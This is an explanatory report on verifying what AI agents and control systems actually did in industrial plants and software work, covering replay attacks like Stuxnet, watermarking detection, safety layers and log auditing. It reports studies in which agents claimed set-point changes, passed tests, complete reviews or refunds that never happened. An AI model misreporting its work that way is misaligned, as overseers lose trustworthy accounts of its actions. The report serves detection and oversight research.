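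The copies were a control and made this result inevitable. Ma and colleagues also prove in general that if two causes produce readings with the same probability distribution, any method that uses only those readings has a balanced accuracy of one half, however large the model. To tell the causes apart, the operators would need other evidence, such as a maintenance record, a sensor's self-test, a second independent instrument or a security log.

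Classifiers do better at separating a fault in the process from a false measurement. Ma and colleagues' method had an AUC of 0.873 on the chemical benchmark and 0.895 on the simulated wind farm. It relies partly on real faults tending to spread to connected parts of the plant, while a false reading often affects only its own channel. In their simulations, though, the false readings went only to the supervisory monitor. If a controller had acted on them, their effects could also have spread through the plant. On real turbine faults mixed with artificial attacks, the method labelled nearly everything as an attack when it used the threshold learned from simulations, so they had to reset the threshold using normal data from the turbines.

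A physical check can't always show why an action failed. Suppose an agent reports that it ordered valve MV101 to open but the valve jammed. Sensors would show a closed valve and zero flow, but they would show the same if the agent had never sent the command. A network capture could show whether it did.

Investigators faced a similar ambiguity at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) report in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 or early 2010. Centrifuges of that type often broke, and people had blamed earlier problems on mechanical or operating failures. But more broke than expected in a fairly short time, and Albright and colleagues concluded that the Stuxnet malware could have been responsible.

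### Replayed readings and Stuxnet

Stuxnet took over the computers that controlled the centrifuges and made the centrifuges spin abnormally fast until they tore apart. According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack and replayed them in a loop during the attack. Neither the alarm software nor the control room staff received the real speeds.

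Replay is hard to detect because it uses genuine readings recorded earlier. Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking*, point out that values recorded in a steady state have the right statistics to pass ordinary detectors. If the plant is meant to hold a constant speed, its commands now are much like those when the recording was made, so the old readings match what a model predicts from the current commands. *DynaMark* (2025), which covers machine tool controllers, reaches the same conclusion mathematically. If the recording comes from the same operating conditions, the residuals (the differences between the readings and the model's predictions) are statistically indistinguishable from normal ones.

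If an attacker replays old sensor readings, a reading from an independent channel could expose the replay, since the attacker would have to forge that reading too. Without such a channel, the plant needs a way to test whether its readings are current.

### A secret signal in the commands

One published method, called physical or dynamic watermarking, adds a small, secret random signal to the commands. Current readings contain the plant's response to that signal, whereas an old recording contains the response to an earlier one.

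*On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) gives a simple version of the test. Suppose the sensors measure the whole state, and call their readings $z_k$. The controller chooses a command $\bar{u}_k$, and the plant receives $\bar{u}_k + s_k$, where $s_k$ is the secret signal. The residual is

$$r_{k+1} = z_{k+1} - A z_k - B(\bar{u}_k + s_k).$$

With true readings, everything cancels except the random disturbance, which has nothing to do with $s_k$. If the readings are $\tau$ steps old, the residual becomes

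$$r_{k+1} = B(\bar{u}_{k-\tau} - \bar{u}_k) + B(s_{k-\tau} - s_k) + \varepsilon_{k-\tau}.$$

In a steady state the first term is close to zero, which is why replay works against an ordinary detector. But the second term contains $-Bs_k$, because the detector subtracted a response that the old readings don't include. The residual is now correlated with the secret signal:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{k+1} s_k^{\top}] = -B\Sigma,$$

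where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the signal, a measure of its strength. A detector that knows the signal can test for this correlation.

The signal also disturbs the plant, and a stronger signal disturbs it more. For example, if the signal's effect on each reading is a tenth the size of the ordinary noise, the correlation stands out from the noise by three standard deviations after about 900 readings, or 15 minutes at one reading a second. Doubling the signal reduces this to about four minutes but also doubles the unwanted movement in the plant.

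Engineers can choose the signal's strength by setting a limit on the loss of control performance and looking for the signal that gives the best detection within that limit. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) describes a way to add the signal without redesigning the controller, and a way to evaluate both detection and the loss of performance. DynaMark varies the strength according to the operating conditions and the detector's confidence. Azzam and colleagues warn that the loss of performance may still be unacceptable in safety-critical systems.

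Many of the pumps and valves in SWaT can only be on or off, so a small random signal can't be added to their commands. Switching them at random would be a much larger intervention. Urbina and colleagues decided against one set of experiments on the real pumps because rapid switching would have damaged them.

Most of the theory also assumes an explicit model of the plant and a small number of measurements, according to *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026), which tries to extend the method to controllers that use cameras.

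The secret signal also doesn't remove the limit that Pasqualetti and colleagues found. In a linear plant, the response to the signal adds to the response to everything else. Adding it to both sides of the equation that defines an undetectable attack leaves the two sides equal, so an attack that was undetectable without the signal remains undetectable with it. The signal exposes replay because the attacker sends old readings that lack the response to the current signal. In the undetectable attacks that Pasqualetti and colleagues describe, the readings still contain that response.

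## What do AI agents do in plants, and how are their actions recorded?

An AI agent working in a plant normally has permission to act, unlike an intruder, who has to forge readings or take over devices to affect the plant. The agent sends its commands through software that the plant's engineers control, and that software can limit what the agent does and keep an execution log. In 2026, two research groups published accounts of agents running real machines, and in both cases some of the agents' reports were wrong.

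### Advice, set points and device commands

An agent that only gives advice affects the plant only when a person acts on its advice. The network record then contains that person's command but no trace of the agent. An agent that changes a set point gives an existing controller a new target, such as a higher temperature, and the controller adjusts the valves or heaters to reach it. An agent that sends a device command acts directly on one piece of equipment, for example by switching on a pump.

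An auditor can check a single stored value to confirm that someone raised a set point. But the controller makes the valve movements that follow, and they also depend on other conditions in the plant.

*ADMITBench*, a white paper from the company Refiant and Imperial College London (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes three levels of authority an agent can have. An advisory system can explain and recommend. A supervised system can propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve. A constrained autonomous system can choose from a fixed set of actions within set operating limits. An agent's authority can shrink during an incident, for instance when sensor data become unreliable, but the agent can't expand it by arguing that a bigger action is necessary.

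Language models rarely control equipment directly so far. According to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), companies typically use them on business networks, perhaps with data exported from the plant. (CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and operational technology includes industrial control systems.) Other kinds of machine learning are more common near the equipment. Some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping the process in a known safe state. These models output numbers and write no account of their actions, so an auditor has no agent report to verify and can only compare the outputs with what the equipment then did.

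Published tests of language-model agents also differ in whether they used physical equipment. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) and *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used real machines. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) used a simulated chemical plant, and *Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) used a recording of SWaT.

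| Study | Plant | What the agent could do | Evidence of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joo and Kim | Real air-handling plant | Change one set point per run | Log of every command, read-back, sensors |
| Penkov and colleagues | Real sputtering machine | Write and run programs for the machine | Machine logs, X-ray measurement of the product |
| Vyas and Mercangöz | Simulated chemical plant | Change set points and feed rate, start standby pumps and auxiliary equipment | The simulator's own state |
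| Gopali and colleagues | Recorded SWaT data | Propose draining a tank | A forecast adjusted by a formula |

### An air-handling plant with a single path for commands

Joo and Kim ran their agents on a plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Several research groups use the plant every day. A PLC controls its commercial chiller, drying unit and air handler, and a server beside the plant stores all measurements about every 15 seconds.

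The agents could change a set point only through one program, called the safety layer. For each command, the program checks in order:

1. whether the set point is on the list allowed for that run
2. whether the new value is within the permitted range
3. whether a person has recently written to the plant
4. whether the change respects limits on the value, the size of each step, the change per hour, the total change and the waiting time between changes.

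If the command passes, the program writes the value, reads it back and records the command. It also records the commands it refuses.

In eight of the 14 live runs, the agent had to raise the dew point (a measure of moisture) of the air leaving the chamber to between −24 and −21 °C. In the other six, it had to warm the chamber by about 0.6 °C. The agent knew the goal, but it had to learn from refusals which set point it could change and by how much.

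The agents sent 61 commands to the safety layer, which refused 25. Fifteen of the refused commands were for a set point that wasn't allowed in that run, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. Eleven of those 15 were attempts to change the chilled-water temperature. This was a reasonable idea, since the plant's documentation advises adjusting it together with the supply-air temperature, but the agents weren't allowed to change it. The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs.

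The read-back in this plant gives fast but narrow evidence. It shows that the controller holds the new set point, and the chamber itself responds much more slowly. Raising the supply-air set point by 1 °C eventually warms the chamber by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C, with a time constant of about three hours. In a simple response with time constant $T$, the share of the change completed after time $t$ is

$$1 - e^{-t/T}.$$

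After one hour that is 28 per cent, or about 0.05 °C for each degree of set point. An auditor could confirm the new set point almost at once but would need hours of temperature readings to confirm its effect. Other people's experiments also warm the chamber.

The agents' reports were much less reliable than the log. In at least four of the 14 runs, an agent reported set-point changes that it had not made. In one run, the agent sent no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes during that time, four of them with read-back values. Twice it noticed that the set point had not moved and attributed the difference to the plant.

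The physical checks used to detect intruders would have found nothing, because no set point changed and the plant's records were consistent with one another. The log could disprove the agent's report because every write during the runs had to pass through the safety layer, so a change with no log entry had not happened. If the agent had a second route to the controller, a missing entry would be much weaker evidence that no change had been made.

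Joo and Kim also measured how many of the agents' factual claims were supported by the prompt or a tool's output in the same turn. For GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, 24 to 68 per cent of the claims in a run had no such support. For gpt-5.6-sol, a closed model that read the plant's data in every turn, the figure was 4 to 19 per cent. An unsupported claim could still be true, since the agent might have remembered a correct reading from an earlier turn. Two language models judged the claims, and one of them was gpt-5.6-sol itself, although the two gave very similar scores for each run.

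Giving the agent fresh data seemed to help. In two runs with GLM-5.2, the test program put the current readings in every prompt and repeated the request when the agent answered without using a tool. The unsupported share was 31 to 38 per cent, compared with 47 to 59 per cent in similar runs without these measures. The two runs were also shorter, so this is weak evidence.

A command log also helps identify when equipment changes state without a command. The plant's drying unit sometimes stops under its own automatic control. In a separate test on recorded data, agents had to explain two unscheduled stops that were easy to mistake for faults. The record of control actions showed no command before either stop. A status signal alone could be misleading, since the operators had already learned that the unit can report normal operation during an abnormal cycle.

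### A sputtering machine that accepted commands and did nothing

Penkov and colleagues used a magnetron sputtering machine, which uses plasma in a vacuum chamber to knock atoms off a block of material and coat a surface with them. Their agent had to make X-ray mirrors from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. The agent wrote recipes, which are programs in the machine's own language, and submitted them to the control software. A workstation interpreted each recipe and sent short sequences to the motor controllers that moved the sample and opened the shutter.

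The agent reached the machine through 17 tools. Twelve of them only read information. Four others check, upload, start or abort recipes, and the last one sends commands directly to devices. The agent's access key covered every tool except the last one. The control software checked every call against the key and applied interlocks, which are rules that block an action under dangerous conditions.

Any tool that changes something returns "success" as soon as the control software accepts the request. If an interlock then blocks the action or an alarm stops it, only the event log records this. A caller therefore can't treat "success" as proof that the action was completed. For example, an abort call returns immediately, but the shutdown takes about 30 seconds, and an open message on the operator's screen can stall it until someone dismisses the message.

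The control software once accepted a command to turn on a power supply, then discarded it without logging anything. The tool for direct device commands expects a different format for a power supply than for a valve, and the command used the wrong one. The caller believed the supply was on, but it stayed off. The recipe-writing agent did not make this mistake, because its key did not include that tool. But any agent with the tool could have reported in good faith that the supply was on, and the log would have had no entry to explain the error.

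Penkov and colleagues recommend a read-back after each command, but read-backs can fail too. In the agent's first run on the real machine, the read-back from the power supplies was out of date, and the agent couldn't see that they were delivering 0 volts and that there was no plasma. The lead author, standing at the machine, saw no glow and ordered the run stopped. The agent later reported that part of the first layer had been deposited, when nothing had. The outdated read-back may explain the error.

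The study contains several other cases in which a step appeared to have worked:

| What the agent or caller could see | What had happened |
|---|---|
| The software accepted a command to a power supply | The software discarded it and the supply stayed off |
| The read-back from the power supplies showed no problem | The supplies were delivering 0 volts |
| The recipe finished waiting for a target pressure | A brief surge of gas ended the wait, and the chamber never reached the intended pressure |
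| The recipe ran to its last step | The operator had forgotten to load a sample |
| The software found no errors in the recipe | The layer pairs came out about 20 per cent too thick |

If the connection to the machine drops during a command, the caller can't know whether the machine carried it out. Sending the command again could be harmful, since toggling a valve twice puts it back where it started. The software that links the agent to the machine therefore repeats only read requests afterward, and the caller has to check the machine's state.

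Labels can also be wrong. Before the runs on the real machine, the lead author found that the names of the argon and nitrogen valves were swapped in its configuration. The emulator, a software copy of the machine used for practice, had the same error. If an agent had opened the valve labelled "argon", nitrogen would have flowed into the chamber. The agent's report, the command log and the read-back would still have agreed with each other, because all three used the same configuration.

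The best evidence about the finished mirrors came from outside the control system. An outside facility measured the layers with X-rays, and a person entered the results in a laboratory notebook where the agent could not change them. The first two mirrors missed the target thickness by 20.5 and 19.6 per cent because the machine deposited carbon faster than its calibration record indicated. The agent used the measurements to correct its recipe, and the next two mirrors were within 2.26 and 0.79 per cent of the target.

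The study's lead author owns the company that sells the control software, and nobody deliberately tried to break its safety features, so the favourable account of those features deserves some caution. The list of 16 defects is more convincing because many of them are in the company's own products.

### Testing an action before it happens

The safety layer at the air-handling plant applies fixed limits to each command before it goes out. These limits are simple and hard to dispute, but a command can stay within all of them and still make matters worse. Vyas and Mercangöz compared more elaborate checks on a simulated plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column.

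The simulation has eight ordinary controllers, 22 alarms and 11 interlocks. When a fault appears, an agent can propose up to three commands, such as lowering the feed rate and starting a standby pump. A basic check rejects commands that the plant's interface doesn't recognise or whose values are out of range. The proposal then goes through one of five arrangements:

- **No further check.** The plant receives the first valid proposal.
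- **A second model.** Another call to the same language model reviews the proposal.
- **A simulated plant.** A copy of the plant runs the proposal for 30 minutes of simulated time, and the program compares the outcome with doing nothing.
- **Written rules.** A program checks whether the proposal cites real evidence, identifies the hazard, follows the operating procedures and stays within the agent's authority.
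- **Written rules and a simulation.** The proposal has to pass the rules and then a 30-minute simulation.

The written rules sensibly require the agent to cite evidence from a trusted record of measurements, alarms and equipment states. The agent's own diagnosis doesn't count as evidence, however confident it is.

The simulation in the last arrangement tests how close a proposal would bring the plant to a dangerous limit. For a quantity $s$ with normal value $s_{\text{nom}}$ and upper limit $L$, the safety margin is

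$$m = \frac{L - s}{L - s_{\text{nom}}},$$

which is 1 at the normal value and 0 at the limit. The program rejects a proposal if the simulated plant crosses a limit, or if its smallest margin is more than 0.2 below the smallest margin without any action. The pressure in the column, for example, is normally 1.0 bar and triggers an interlock at 1.35 bar. Suppose pressure is the tightest constraint and would peak at 1.14 bar if the agent did nothing, a margin of 0.6. The program would then reject any proposal that took the pressure above 1.21 bar, where the margin is 0.4, although the plant could still run at that pressure.

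Vyas and Mercangöz tested each arrangement on 20 fault scenarios, and the table shows how many ended in a plant stop. Without an agent, 18 did. GPT-5 nano appears twice because they tested it under two schedules, one that let it act repeatedly while a fault lasted and one that called it only after certain events.

| Check | GPT-5 nano, repeated | GPT-5 nano, after events | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
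|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Second model | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulated plant | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Written rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The agents helped in every arrangement, but the extra checks made a clear difference only for GPT-5 nano acting repeatedly and for Llama, the smallest model. Each combination was run only once, so a difference of one or two stops may be chance. The second model is the least promising check. It made results worse in two of the five columns, perhaps because a model that misunderstands a fault tends to approve its own mistake.

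Llama may have improved with written rules because filling in the structured form they require guided it to a usable command, not because the rules blocked bad ones. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the unchecked Llama agent did nothing, but with the rules it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes.

In one scenario, a drum was leaking. Without a check, GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's target level, which made the plant draw out more liquid. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, but would have run for 46 if nobody had intervened. With the simulated plant as a check, the agent's accepted action reduced the feed rate and raised a temperature target, and the drum kept enough liquid until the leak ended.

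These results are optimistic about simulation because the copy used for checking was identical to the plant, whereas a model of a real plant would contain errors. Vyas and Mercangöz also paused the plant's clock while the agent and the check were running. With Mistral and the simulated plant, an average decision took 405 seconds, during which a real fault would have continued.

### A planner tested on SWaT data

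Gopali and colleagues built a similar check for the tank in SWaT's stage 3. A forecasting model, TimesFM, predicts the next 24 readings of the level sensor LIT301. If the prediction exceeds 1,000 mm, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, proposes three ways to drain the tank. The program estimates each proposal's effect and picks the one with the lowest predicted peak, if it is better than doing nothing.

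The program doesn't simulate the valve or the water. It takes the forecast level $\hat{y}_t$ at step $t$ and subtracts the water that the proposal is supposed to remove:

$$\hat{y}'_t = \hat{y}_t + \mu \cdot \min(t+1,\, \delta).$$

Here $\mu$ is the drain rate, a negative number in millimetres per step, and $\delta$ is the number of steps the drain stays open. Draining 20 mm a step for ten steps lowers the forecast by 200 mm from the tenth step onwards. The formula can be used to reject a proposal to add water to a nearly full tank. But it assumes that the drain will work, so a proposal to open the drain would be approved even if the valve were jammed.

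The drain rates are also hard to believe. The recording has 14,996 rows for about four hours, so one step is roughly a second. The slowest drain suggested in the prompt lowers the water level by 10 mm a step. For a tank with a base of one square metre, that is 10 litres a second, about 30 times the rate at which SWaT purifies water.

The system was tested in 15 trials with artificial attacks. No water moved in any trial, so both the breaches of the 1,000 mm limit and their prevention were predictions. With TimesFM as its forecasting model, the system predicted eight breaches and prevented five. With LSTM it predicted four and prevented all of them, and with TCN it prevented two. The numbers prevented overstate TimesFM's advantage over LSTM, because each version responded to its own forecasts and the TimesFM version had more predicted breaches to prevent.

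Some of the successes would be mistakes in a real plant. Gopali and colleagues describe two of their three attack types as a biased sensor and corrupted readings. In those cases the reading is high, but the tank's level may not be. The planner responded by draining the tank, which accounted for two of the five prevented breaches. The check could not detect the false readings because its forecast started from them.

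### Why approval can't confirm a report

A check made before an action can assess only the proposal, because there is no effect to measure yet. Approval therefore doesn't show whether the agent then sent the command, whether the device carried it out or whether the process responded as predicted.

Vyas and Mercangöz's simulator represents part of this gap by recording four values for each device: what the ordinary controller requests, what remains after the agent's changes, what remains after the interlocks, and what the device does. If a vent can open only to 20 per cent, an approved command to open it fully changes the first three values, but the fourth cannot exceed 20 per cent. A researcher can look up the fourth value in a simulation, but an auditor of a real plant has to infer it.

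Checks on proposals also miss actions that an agent reports but never takes. During the 3 hours and 10 minutes in which the air-handling agent reported changes without sending a command, the safety layer had nothing to examine. The same would have been true of a second model or a simulated plant in its place. Only a later comparison with the log and the stored set point could expose the false reports.

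Misra and colleagues' framework assesses proposed actions offline against a description of a particular plant, and a passing result doesn't authorise anyone to carry out the action. The framework also treats waiting, verifying a reading or calling a person as proper actions when the evidence is poor.

Joo and Kim conclude that the safety layer's log should be the official record of what was done, rather than the agent's account. Their results support this well for set-point changes. The sputtering machine shows that the log needs testing too, because if a program discards a command without logging it, no one could discover the omission by reading the log.

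### Government guidance

CISA published its guidance on 3 December 2025 with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary and covers machine learning in general as well as language models and agents.

The guidance recommends logging the inputs and outputs of AI components with timestamps, so that investigators can trace the AI's decisions. The AI should also have its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. An auditor could then tell an agent's commands from those of a person at the same workstation, which isn't possible from a network address alone. Penkov and colleagues similarly recorded every entry their agent added to the laboratory notebook under the agent's own identity.

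However, a log of an AI system's outputs doesn't record what the equipment did. The air-handling agent's false reports were outputs too, so a complete log would have included them. The guidance comes closer to a physical check when it suggests training staff to test AI output against other sources, such as temperature and vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. With the sputtering machine, for example, a person saw that the plasma was missing, which the read-back had not shown.

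CISA advises plant owners to limit AI control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because a problem can grow before operators notice it. Where an AI system changes the control program itself, CISA recommends adding points where a person must step in, triggered by safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors. The guidance also says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

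It also prefers designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the plant. This suits an agent that only gives advice, but one that changes set points can't fully follow the preference because it needs some way to send commands. The nearest alternative is a single checked path like the one at the air-handling plant.

The guidance asks owners to decide in advance when the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control, for example when the AI's performance falls below a set level. Emergency plans should cover failures of the AI system and explain how to bypass or replace it. Operators need to keep practising manual control, because they may lose the skill if the AI normally does the work.

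## How far do AI agents' reports match their own logs?

The false reports at the air-handling plant and the sputtering machine came from too few runs to show how often agents misreport. Researchers have checked many more reports from coding agents, which read and edit files and run commands for software developers. The software around these agents logs each command, so researchers can compare thousands of reports with what the agents did. Nearly all of this evidence comes from software work, and none of it from plants. The rates may not carry over to plants, because a coding agent can often run a test and see the result at once, whereas the test chamber took hours to respond to a new set point.

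### What reports leave out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' work with coding agents. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, the individual commands that the agents issued. The paper compares the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls, and its final message, which serves as its report. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the surrounding software generates the log.

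To compare prose with commands, the researchers sorted the actions in both into six types: reading, writing, executing, using the network, organising work (such as updating a task list), and other. Each record then became a sequence of these types.

The first measure, omission, is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. It averaged 0.906, so the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. The score is high partly because the reports made few claims and the method matched each claim to at most one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. A report with those numbers can't score below 0.93, even if every claim is true. Omission also counts a routine file search and a deleted folder equally, so it is a poor measure of whether a report left out anything important.

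The second measure, recoverability, tests how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. A language model received only the report and listed the types of action the report implied. Compared with the real log, its lists averaged an F1 of 0.202. The score was no better when the agent had kept to its plan.

The third measure, repair, tests whether a report resembles the plan more than the log. For a report $R$, a plan $P$ and a log $L$, it is

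$$\mathrm{Rep} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|},$$

where LCS is the length of the longest series of actions that appears in both records in the same order, and $|R|$ is the length of the report. Suppose an agent planned to read a file, change it and run the tests, but instead read it and changed it twice. If its report implies reading, writing and testing, all three actions fit the plan and two fit the log, so the repair score is $1 - 2/3$, or about 0.33.

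The median score was zero, so reports were not generally biased toward the plan. But the score rose as the agents' actions departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation may be an artefact of the measures, because both depend on the log. A log that contains little of the plan will also contain little of a report that resembles the plan. The relationship remained after Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich adjusted for the lengths of the three records.

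They also tried to count false claims, but their method was unreliable. A language model classified 35.3 per cent of the claims as unsupported. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 67 per cent, but they accepted only 36 per cent when they checked by hand. They therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3 per cent. Some individual cases are still clear. In one, an agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log contains only searches through the test files and no test run.

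Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used developers' complaints to find false reports. They searched 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Inaccurate self-reporting, such as claiming that a failed upload had succeeded, occurred in 22.58 per cent of these episodes, or about 3,600. This figure is a share of complaints rather than sessions, and it leaves out any false reports that developers didn't notice, which an auditor would most need to find.

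The share of episodes with inaccurate self-reporting grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of complaints fell. When Tang and colleagues tested code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the growth was not statistically significant in either group. Some of the growth may therefore come from the rising number of command-line sessions, where false reports make up a larger share of complaints.

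The two studies draw partly on the same data, since 5,785 of the sessions that Tang and colleagues used also come from SWE-chat. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which looks for agents that overstate their success, also takes some of its 8,600 transcripts from SWE-chat.

### Reports of unfinished work

Because records of ordinary sessions seldom show exactly what the agent should have done, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) set the tasks themselves in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked 12 recent models to review collections of files, for example to check a billing service for security flaws. They counted a file as read if the agent had received even one line unique to it. In 67.9 per cent of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread.

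Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8 per cent ended with an explicit claim that the review was complete, 27.5 per cent didn't mention the gap, and only 19.6 per cent disclosed it. The share that didn't disclose it ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna.

The false claims also hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of them, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8 per cent, but their users at least knew this.

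These rates come from long, tedious tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. A plant agent that changes one set point has much less unfinished work to hide than one that must inspect several hundred instruments.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' claims with the final state of a database in simulated customer service. An agent might tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the database contained no refund. Such false claims of success made up 45 per cent of failures in the airline tasks and 47 per cent in the retail tasks, but only 3 per cent in the telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the state independently. The telecom result is encouraging for checking agents' claims against a second source of evidence. But it comes from a single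 set of tasks that also differed in other ways, and Advani says that more are needed to establish the cause.

Advani also tested whether other language models could detect the false claims from the transcripts. None had an AUC above 0.65 on these tasks, even with the full task specification, because they treated a confident closing message as evidence of success. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83. The nearest parallel for a physical task is *From Language to Action* (2026), in which a language model controlling a simulated robot sometimes judged a task successful when the simulator showed that it had failed.

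### Error, omission, overstatement and deception

A false or incomplete report can arise in several ways, and each requires different evidence to identify.

| Type | What the agent did | Evidence that could identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Repeated false information that it had received | A log of what its tools returned |
| Omission | Left out something the reader needed to know | A log of its actions and a rule about what to report |
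| Overstated completion | Claimed work that it had not done | A log of its actions |
| Deception | Said something it held to be false in order to mislead | Evidence of what it held to be true and what it was trying to achieve |

Logs are good for detecting omissions and overstated completion, and they can also identify some honest errors. With the sputtering machine, a log of tool outputs would show that the agent had received an outdated read-back before it reported a layer that didn't exist. But in the file reviews, the agents had the record of which files they had opened, so bad tool output can't explain their false claims.

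A mismatch between an agent's report and its log doesn't establish deception. An agent that summarised its work carelessly, or had learned in training to end every task with a claim of success, would leave the same log as one that set out to mislead. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without requiring a judgement about intent, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say their results don't show intent. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause in 48 per cent of cases of inaccurate self-reporting.

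Developers sometimes have evidence about what a model held to be true, which a log of actions doesn't contain. Two findings from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, depend on such evidence. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is more willing than its other recent models to follow instructions to assert claims it knows to be false. In a separate document, Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

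An operator who needs to know whether a valve is open can treat all these false reports the same way. The cause matters later, when choosing a fix, because a better sensor could prevent an honest mistake but wouldn't stop an agent from claiming work it never did.

### Comparing a report with outside records

An auditor can look for mismatches systematically by reconciling the agent's account with records captured outside the agent. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe a design for agents that investigate faults in computer systems. It works as follows:

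1. For each step, the agent records what it intended, which tool it used and with what inputs, what it observed and what it concluded.
2. Meanwhile, three separate programs record the session. One sits between the agent and its tools and copies every request and reply. Another logs each command typed into the operating system, and a third records every file that someone creates, changes or deletes. The agent can read these logs but can't change them.
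3. After the session, another program matches the agent's account to the captured records in both directions. A captured call that the agent left out is a hidden action, and a step with no captured call is a fabricated one.
4. For each matched pair, the program compares the name of the tool and the inputs. In one example, an agent reports a search in the Montreal region, but the captured request was for Ashburn.
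5. The program writes a fidelity score between 0 and 1, based on how many calls appear in both records, how many details match, and how many actions the agent hid or fabricated.

The list of mismatches is more useful than the score. If 99 of 100 calls match, a simple average would give 0.99 even if the one that doesn't shut down a database. Vispute and Kadam have tried the recording format on a working agent, but they haven't yet published mismatch rates or a full evaluation.

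They also acknowledge that the agent's reasons are known only from its own account. An agent investigating a database failure might check whether the database is accepting connections because it is working through a fixed list of possible faults, or because an error message prompted the check. The captured command is the same in both cases. The agent could also have made up a tidy explanation afterwards.

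Outside records can still contradict a stated reason, as when an agent says it wanted to rule out a fault in the network's address system but the log shows that it never checked that system. Records that agree with a stated reason are much weaker evidence. If an agent reports that it opened MV101 "to refill the tank", the historian can show that the level was low at the time, which makes the reason plausible but doesn't prove that the agent acted because of the low level.

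### When is a log complete?

Checking an agent's report requires an outside record, which most agent software doesn't provide. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found that in all of them, only the harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, writes the record.

Such a record can be incomplete even if no one has tampered with it. The harness of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model again, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records looked complete but lacked calls, either for this reason or because the harness had rejected an argument.

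A hash chain is a common way to protect a log. Each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so a later change to any entry breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues tested this protection by making a harness write false records as it ran. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted an invented sentence in another 14. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them. A second log, kept by a program outside the harness, exposed all 28 as false.

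In a later, stricter test, with the comparison rules fixed before the records existed, comparison with the second log exposed 64 of 66 alterations and produced no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Language models that read only the harness's record did far worse. In an earlier set, the model with the fewest false alarms noticed about half of the altered records.

It also matters where the second log gets its data. In another experiment, a program changed the output of failed software tests to a pass before it reached the model or the harness's record, so the outside log of the model's messages contained the same false result. A separate record of how each process had ended exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. In a plant, a log of the agent's messages would likewise repeat any false read-back the agent received.

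*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) sets out what an organisation must do before it can say that every external action is logged. The organisation first has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. It then has to match the agent's log against a record that the agent doesn't write and that every relevant action must reach. The matching has to run in both directions to find both logged actions that never happened and actions that the log left out.

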